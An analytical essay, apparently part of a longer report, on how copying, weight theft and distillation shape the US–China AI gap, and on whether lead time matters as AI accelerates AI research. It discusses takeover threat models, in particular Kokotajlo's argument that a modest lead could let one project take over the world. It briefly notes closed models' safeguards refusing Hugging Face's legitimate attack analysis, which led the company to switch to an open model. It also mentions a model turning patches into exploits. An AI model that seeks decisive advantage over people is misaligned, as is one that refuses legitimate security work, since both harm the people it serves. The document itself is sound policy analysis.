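A copy can help a rival in two ways. It can be usable, meaning that it does what the original does, and it can be instructive, meaning that the rival can learn from it how to make the next version. A copy can be one without the other. A soldier can fire a captured rifle, for instance, without learning how to make one.

### A bomber and a piece of software

In the second half of 1944, three American B-29 bombers landed mostly intact in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, and it kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber part by part. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949.

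Even with three specimens, the Soviet engineers could not copy everything. American factories rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch and Soviet factories in millimetres, so the engineers had to recalculate the thickness of many parts to keep the aircraft from becoming too heavy or too weak. They also used Soviet engines and guns. Suppliers across the country had to learn to make unfamiliar materials, instruments and electronics.

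This made the Tu-4 slow to build, but in building it Soviet industry learned how to make nearly everything in a modern bomber. The Tu-4 first flew four years and eight months after the B-29. Tupolev's later Tu-95, which drew on the Tu-4, first flew only seven months after its American counterpart, the B-52. Copying was only part of the reason for the shorter gap, because German engineers taken to the Soviet Union after the war helped design the Tu-95's engines.

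People who obtained a copy of EternalBlue could use it but learned very little from it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote EternalBlue to break into computers running Windows. It was an exploit, which is software that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Four weeks later, the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

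The attackers did not have to find the flaw themselves, and having EternalBlue did little to help them find another. EternalBlue also lost value quickly. Microsoft had released a fix in March, so the exploit worked only on computers whose owners had not installed it.

### Where AI weights fit

The weights of an AI model are nearly as easy to copy as an exploit. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. A rival with a copy still needs chips to run it. Florian Brand said in a July 2026 conversation with Lambert that just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips.

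| Copy | Time from getting the original to using the copy | What the new owner needs | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 | Four to five years | Factories, materials, engines and instruments | A lot about building bombers |
| EternalBlue | Four weeks | Skilled programmers | Little about finding other flaws |
| AI weights | Probably days | Chips, and engineers to run the model | Something about training the next model |

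Weights are more versatile than a single exploit, because a model can produce new tools. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Weights also teach a rival more than EternalBlue does. They reveal the model's size and design, and the rival can train the model further or have it write training material for another model. But they don't come with the original training data, the training method or the team that developed the model. An AI engineer can't tell from the billions of numbers in the file how training arrived at them, whereas a Soviet engineer could measure a part of the B-29 and work out how to make it.

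### Why the gap opens again

A copied model brings a rival level with the leader for one generation at most. If a rival is normally eight months behind, copying the leader's best model cuts the gap to zero that day. The copy does not improve, so the gap then grows by a month every month. After eight months, the rival's own models are as good as the copy, and the gap is back to eight months.

Over those eight months the average gap is four months, so copying a new model every eight months would halve the rival's average lag. Copying every four months would cut it to two months, but the rival would never take the lead. This assumes that copying neither speeds up the rival's own research nor leads the rival to neglect it.

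The Tu-4 had the same limitation. The American B-47 jet bomber first flew seven months after the Tu-4. By late 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters had made daylight raids over Korea too dangerous for the B-29, and such raids would have been just as dangerous for its copy, the Tu-4.

Kimi K3 may have gained some of its ability from American models, although it is not a copy of any of them. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026. By September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

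### Open release

Four Chinese companies, Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the strongest open-weight models. Other Chinese companies, such as Tencent and the food-delivery company Meituan, also publish theirs. In the United States, Nvidia and several start-ups release open-weight models. Google and OpenAI have released some too, but keep their best models closed.

These companies have different reasons for giving their models away:

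- Some hope to sell something else. Lambert thinks Alibaba's popular small models bring developers to its cloud business.
- Some are responding to competitors. Baidu, a Chinese company that had been committed to closed models, changed its policy after DeepSeek released R1, according to Epoch AI.
- Some want outside help. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that outsiders would make open models safer by examining them, and would also improve them.
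- Chinese companies have their government's encouragement. In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly committed China to openness as a strategy.

These reasons for publishing weights can change. By April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first and offer open versions "eventually". A company that is behind gives up little by publishing, because customers can already buy a better model elsewhere, while the leader would be giving away the product it sells. If this explains much of why companies publish, a Chinese company that took the lead might stop.

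Open release lets anyone with enough chips run a model that Epoch estimates is about four months behind the closed frontier. It also frees users from the original developer's restrictions. Brand recalls that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026. GPT and Claude refused because of their safeguards, so the company used an open-weight GLM model instead.

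A new model may still take time to spread. Lambert thought outsiders might need an extra month before they could adapt a model as large as Kimi K3 and use it widely. Brand expected a shorter delay because companies that run open-weight models now often receive the weights before release.

Open-weight models have been less useful for teaching rivals to build their own. An American start-up can download the best Chinese models, study them and train on their outputs. Yet Lambert reports that American companies are struggling to match them because training a good model takes a lot of institutional expertise. In July 2026 neither he nor Brand would put an American company among the top developers of open-weight models, though both thought one might join them by the end of the year. This is fairly good evidence that a copy alone is not enough to match the original. But many of the American companies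 are new to releasing models, and some are aiming for models that customers can easily adapt rather than the highest scores.

### Theft

A thief could also copy a closed model, including one its developer had not yet released. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security against such theft.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
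|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable for frontier models and would take years of work, with help from national security agencies. A year later, in May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights, meant to stop most criminals and corporate spies but not a state that specifically targeted the company. That description puts Anthropic still below RAND's level 4 at the time.

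The public record contains leaks and stolen documents, but little about stolen frontier weights. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. EternalBlue was usable, though its users learned little from it. Ding's documents, by contrast, did not give a rival a working model, but they might help it train several generations of models.

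The main American accusations of 2026 concern distillation, not the theft of weights, though news reports can blur the two. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract models, but the White House memorandum it covers is about distillation campaigns.

No theft of weights has been disclosed, but one could have happened, since a thief would want to hide it and the victim might not notice. The scale of the alleged distillation is weak evidence against theft, because a company that had Claude's weights could run Claude on its own machines instead of sending Anthropic millions of questions. A government that stole weights might still keep them for its own use.

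### How distillation works

In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model helps to train a "student". In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The developer writes questions or tasks in the area it wants to improve.
2. The teacher answers them.
3. The developer discards the poor answers.
4. The developer trains the student to make the remaining answers more likely.

The last step works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the student assigns probability p to the teacher's next token, its loss, or penalty, is −ln p. The loss is 1.61 when p is 20%, and it falls to 0.22 if training raises p to 80%. Over many answers, the student learns to write like the teacher.

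Distillation originally meant something richer. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, trained the student on the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. If the teacher gives token w a probability q(w) and the student gives it p(w), the loss is:

−Σ q(w) ln p(w)

The sum covers every possible token, so the student also learns how much probability the teacher gave to each alternative. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, but someone with a model's weights can calculate all the probabilities. A rival can therefore train a student more effectively with stolen or open weights than with answers bought from a closed model.

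Developers can distil a model with surprisingly little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough for DeepSeek's R1. The table shows how well R1's skills carried over when DeepSeek distilled it into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA contains hard science questions.

| Student's size (parameters) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
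|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost nearly two-thirds of it on AIME. On GPQA it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A rival can therefore copy one narrow skill into a small, cheap model, but it needs a large model to copy a broad range of skills. Distilled models also tend to recall fewer facts, and Epoch warns that they may do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use.

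Imitation is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning. Brand says a model learns its style from example answers but gets its strongest capabilities from reinforcement learning. A follower still has to build the practice tasks and run that training itself.

A model that starts by imitating another can overtake it by practising on its own, at least at tasks that a program can check. Still, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, goes too far when he says that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

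### What the United States alleges

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), in which the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of the company's terms. The exchanges mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

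In June Anthropic told American lawmakers about a larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. In September Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covered the activity it had disrupted since December. ThePrint's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories in that publication and raised Alibaba's total to 151 million exchanges. The table also gives figures for DeepSeek, from NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* (2026), and for Moonshot, from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

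| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No comparable figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |

The increase may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic alleges that in some of the newer exchanges, DeepSeek and Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own, and also used some of them for training. The number of exchanges therefore overstates the amount of deliberately collected training data.

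Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But it says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, and that other companies saw some of the same activity.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

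Release dates limit what two details in the advisory, as CyberScoop describes it, can show. The advisory lists xAI's Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used in training R1 and another model, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025, after both versions of R1. It also says Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, so Fable can have influenced only the last weeks of training. Moonshot allegedly used 17 other American models, and the older ones had more time to influence the training.

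### Chinese documents and replies

Chinese sources confirm that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, as The Straits Times reported in November 2026. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to train an Alibaba model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

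The documents are better evidence that distillation is widespread than that it keeps China's best models near the frontier. Many describe small models for industry or research. A February 2026 paper by Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o, which was by then nearly two years old. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper but do not tell companies to distil American models.

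China's Commerce Ministry called the American advisory baseless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry described distillation as a common way for models "to learn from each other", according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said American companies' own reports showed that those companies extensively distilled Chinese models, and it accused Washington of double standards. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology.

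In its reply, the Commerce Ministry mostly addresses whether distillation is legitimate, and it does not deny that distillation helps. The ministry has a point that the practice is normal. But developers who publish their weights invite others to learn from them, subject to the licence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. China seems to have taken part of the complaint seriously. NDTV Profit, citing The Information, reports that the authorities opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic alleged that the two companies had passed sensitive customer requests to Claude.

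### How many months does distillation save?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to the American advisory, distillation makes development "significantly shorter", but press reports of the advisory give no figure in months.

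Lambert thinks that when American companies do very well in some niche, Chinese laboratories collect a few examples to get their own training started, which gains them "a few months on a specific domain". He expects the benefit to shrink as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a strong American model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert objects that this would be too slow and expensive, since a large training run may need 20 million to 40 million attempts. Anthropic's figures partly support both views. In February it said DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, but all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges would cover less than 1% of the attempts in such a run. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be more than enough, but outsiders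 don't know how many involved grading, and grading a long attempt costs far more than answering a short question.

Another approach is to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold, based partly on Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats this as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, since Olmo 3 had other improvements too. The formula from the section on compute converts such savings into months, where g is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute.

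| Compute saved by distillation | Months saved if g = 15 | Months saved if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 5-fold | 7.1 | 5.7 |

If "several-fold" means three- to fivefold, distillation saves about four to seven months. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so without distillation they would trail by 11 to 14. The measured lags suggest a smaller effect. They implied a 1.4- to 2-fold advantage for Chinese developers, which is worth only one to three months even if distillation accounts for all of it. Distillation could still save more than that if weaker software or worse data offsets some of the benefit.

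Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described in February "very mixed", and points out that the laboratories may also have used Claude in ways that Anthropic did not track. Anthropic counted exchanges, which vary greatly in length. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, but only MiniMax knows how many it used in training. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Bessent says the government has found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Those watermarks would show where some of the training data came from, but not how much the data improved the models.

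In the missing experiment, a developer would train two copies of the same model identically, except that one would learn from the latest Claude's answers and the other from those of a freely available older model. The difference between them would show how much access to Claude helps. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a result, because a Chinese laboratory would have to reveal how it got Claude's answers.

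Losing access to Claude might hurt Chinese developers less than American officials expect. Lambert says researchers have repeatedly found that the model with the best scores is not the best teacher, and nobody has explained why. One of the best public collections of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, a fairly old open-weight model. If the same is true of the largest models, a developer cut off from Claude could use an open-weight teacher and lose little. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they commit to new restrictions on AI models.

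## What is a lead of months worth if AI speeds up AI research?

The same lag in months can mean a small or large gap in capability between two developers, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. AI now does some of the research that advances it.

Suppose a capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every T months. A rival L months behind then trails by a factor of 2^(L/T). If the capability doubles every four months, a rival eight months behind trails by two doublings, or a factor of 4. If progress becomes three times as fast and the lag stays at eight months, the rival trails by six doublings, or a factor of 64. But if the lag also shrinks to a third, about 2.7 months, the factor is still 4.

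If the rival repeats the leader's path eight months later, the lag stays at eight months even if the gap in capability grows. Suppose the leader's progress triples in speed on 1 January. The rival continues at the old pace until 1 September, by which time the leader has doubled its capability six times and the rival twice. The leader's capability has grown from 4 times the rival's to 64 times, but a backward-looking measurement would show a lag of eight months on every day of the year.

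AI would probably speed up only some of the work of catching up. It can speed up coding, but it does much less to shorten the wait for a data centre or a shipment of chips. The table shows how an eight-month lag changes when progress triples in speed but part of the lag stays fixed.

| Months that stay fixed | New lag in months | Doublings behind | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3 | 8 |
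| 4 | 5.3 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5 | 32 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 6 | 64 |

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a modest lead in AI could let one project take over the world. He was answering people who thought that gradual progress, shared among many projects, would rule this out. He accepted their premise that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and reasoned as follows:

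1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years is worth as much as those 30 years.
3. A project can build up such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it can use all the published ideas as well as the ones it keeps secret.
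4. Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much as research, and investors or a government can support the project for years while it sells nothing.

He put the chance that a single project would be able to take over at 30% or more.

Commenters raised several objections. One was that a project that refuses to sell its technology will run short of money, because in a fast-growing economy its backers will soon be poor compared with the backers of rivals that do sell. Another was that the figure of 30 years comes from large countries, while a company spending a billion dollars a year controls only about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would need a much longer lead. A third reader doubted the historical comparison, because the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel for its tanks.

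In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination, and why it should count for more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. This is a serious gap in the argument, because a 64-fold lead on some measure of capability does not mean a 64-fold lead in power. Navies also needed shipyards to build the fleets that made older ones obsolete.

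In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo himself later pointed out a different mistake, that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compared rival projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that when many projects share in the progress, this strongly and automatically works against a decisive lead. He still thought such a lead was more likely with AI than in the past.

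The correction may go too far. One reader asked whether the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If so, the leader loses no advantage when a rival's lag in time shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, as in the top row of the table.

Kokotajlo's forecast of how companies would behave was half right. He expected the leading ones to "go quiet" and live on investors' money. They have stopped publishing their methods, but they earn billions by selling access to their models, which largely answers the objection about money. Selling access also gives rivals outputs to train on. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project. According to a Lawfare podcast, its "AI 2040" plan would delay superintelligence by having the United States and China make their AI research very transparent to each other. Under his model, this openness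 would also stop either country from building up a large stock of secret ideas.

### Leads that compound

A leader could also pull away economically while rivals keep matching its models. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report based on simulations of a leader and a follower, describes three ways in which an early lead could grow:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner.
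- In a development flywheel, a widely used model gathers data that improves the next model, which attracts more use.
- With a hardware moat, the leader spends its income from AI on more chips, which bring in more income.

The report counts a lead as decisive once the leader's income is 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing. Between 40% and 60% of the 4,000 simulations reached that point, depending on the length of the initial lead and on how capital adjusted. Self-reinforcing research played a part in 96% of those cases. Only 82 simulations reached it through accumulation alone, nearly all through the hardware moat. The median time was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years through accumulation, although some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

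These percentages are shares of combinations of assumptions, so they are not real-world probabilities. The model also has only two blocs, with no allies or third countries, and it tracks income rather than military power.

The results about timing are more useful, because they follow from compounding itself. A weak early response by the follower worked better than a strong late one. When the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, and then tried to slow the leader's research and cut off its means of expansion, it prevented a decisive lead in over 90% of the accumulation cases but in only 12% of the intelligence explosions. If this is roughly right, a follower has to work out which process it is facing while the gap still looks small.

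### What the follower gains

AI research assistants would help followers too. A rival can pay for access to the leader's released models, or download an open-weight model about four months behind the frontier, and use it to write code and run experiments. With capability doubling every four months, the open-weight model is half as capable as the best closed one. But if progress became three times as fast and open-weight models stayed four months behind, they would be three doublings behind and only an eighth as capable. The follower would then be at a greater disadvantage, even though it had better AI help than before.

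ChinaTalk points out that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can code by itself can help build its successor. Coding also seems to be where Chinese developers have learned most from American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that concealing its models' full reasoning, along with other defences, has cut the data distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%. But a coding model's work is hard to hide because the model edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, where the customer can record each step and train a model on the steps that worked.

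AI might also turn tacit skill into something a company can buy, as the PCR machine did with the skill of exceptional technicians. A developer with no experience of running thousands of chips together could use an AI agent to find the faulty ones and restart the job. This is still mostly conjecture. An agent can only supply skills it has learned, and the leading laboratories could keep to themselves any agent trained on their own engineers' work.

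The follower also needs chips to run its AI agents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. As agents do more of the research, a shortage of compute increasingly limits how much research a company can do.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He suggests that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both laboratories have equally good AI. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because experiments often have to wait for earlier results. His figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root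 of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.9).

If an American laboratory doubles its capability every four months, and a rival starts with a quarter of that capability and takes 1.9 times as long to double it, the American laboratory will be nearly 11 times as capable as the rival after a year. Chinese developers have not fallen behind nearly that fast. Either they have made up most of the difference by borrowing from the leaders, or research does not yet depend on compute as much as Parrack expects.

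### Has the acceleration begun?

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. A few days later, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude does.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude was doing most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked from general instructions while a person supervised, which is AL4 on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic used. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. On more than 90% of the research and development, Claude at least did large pieces of work under close direction. It did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

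The rise is too steep to dismiss, but the ratings are not independent. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages, sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then gave the ratings.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If the 26% of work that AI leads now took no time and nothing else had changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude also halved the time spent on the roughly 64% of work on which it collaborates, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. The index is consistent with either speedup, and with one below 1.35 times if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

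A steady Chinese lag would not show that Amodei is wrong, because the lag can stay the same for months after the leader speeds up, as in the example of the two developers. A faster rise in the best models' scores on an unchanged set of tests would be an earlier sign of a speedup.

### How much delay can a lead buy?

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps: put outside evaluators in each company, coordinate among companies in democracies, and then coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argues that the American lead limits the second step, because if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

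However gently the leader slows, the delay it gains before the rival catches up is no longer than its lead. Suppose it is eight months ahead and drops to half speed while the rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after 16 months, when the leader has made eight months of progress, a delay of eight months. At three-quarters speed, the rival takes 32 months to catch up, but the delay is still eight months. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of seven to nine months is too short to provide that delay unless China slows down too.

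ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American advances to follow. The estimate rests partly on work by the Institute for Progress, which estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, far more than the 3.5-fold difference in Parrack's comparison of single laboratories. If the leader slowed down, followers could still learn from its existing models and might catch up, but they would then have nobody to follow and fewer chips than the leader. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on American compute or research methods to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If American developers waited longer to release their models, it expects the lead to stay about the same, because Chinese developers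 would also wait longer for new models to learn from.

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by comparing compute. An American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival could match the rival's research speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. But this depends on export controls remaining effective and on China's chips staying divided among several companies. If four equal Chinese companies pooled their compute, they would have slightly more than the American laboratory. Parrack also argues that a sprint may not be much faster than a steady pace, because safety failures have already set OpenAI back weeks or months through pauses and a cancelled release.

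Opponents of a slowdown treat the lead as a reason not to slow down. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei wants to widen the lead first, and asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Beijing dismissed his plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The measures that gain time for his second step may therefore make the third harder.

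Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. She asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the demand comes less from measurements of Chinese models than from worries about China's talent, electricity, data, commercial success, popular open-weight models and widespread use of AI. In her view, many of these matter little to frontier progress, and people often mistake Chinese plans for achievements. If no lead ever feels safe, people can always argue against regulation by saying the country must get further ahead first.

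She is right that a target with no number can always be moved. But how large a lead a country needs also depends on what the lead is for. A government worried about military power should care about the gap in capability, which can stay the same while the lag shrinks. A government that wants time for safety work needs calendar months. If progress triples in speed and an eight-month lag shrinks to 2.7 months, the leader is still ahead by a factor of 4, but it can pause for only 2.7 months before its rival catches up. On that assumption, a leader that waits to slow down until AI research has accelerated further would have less time for safety work.
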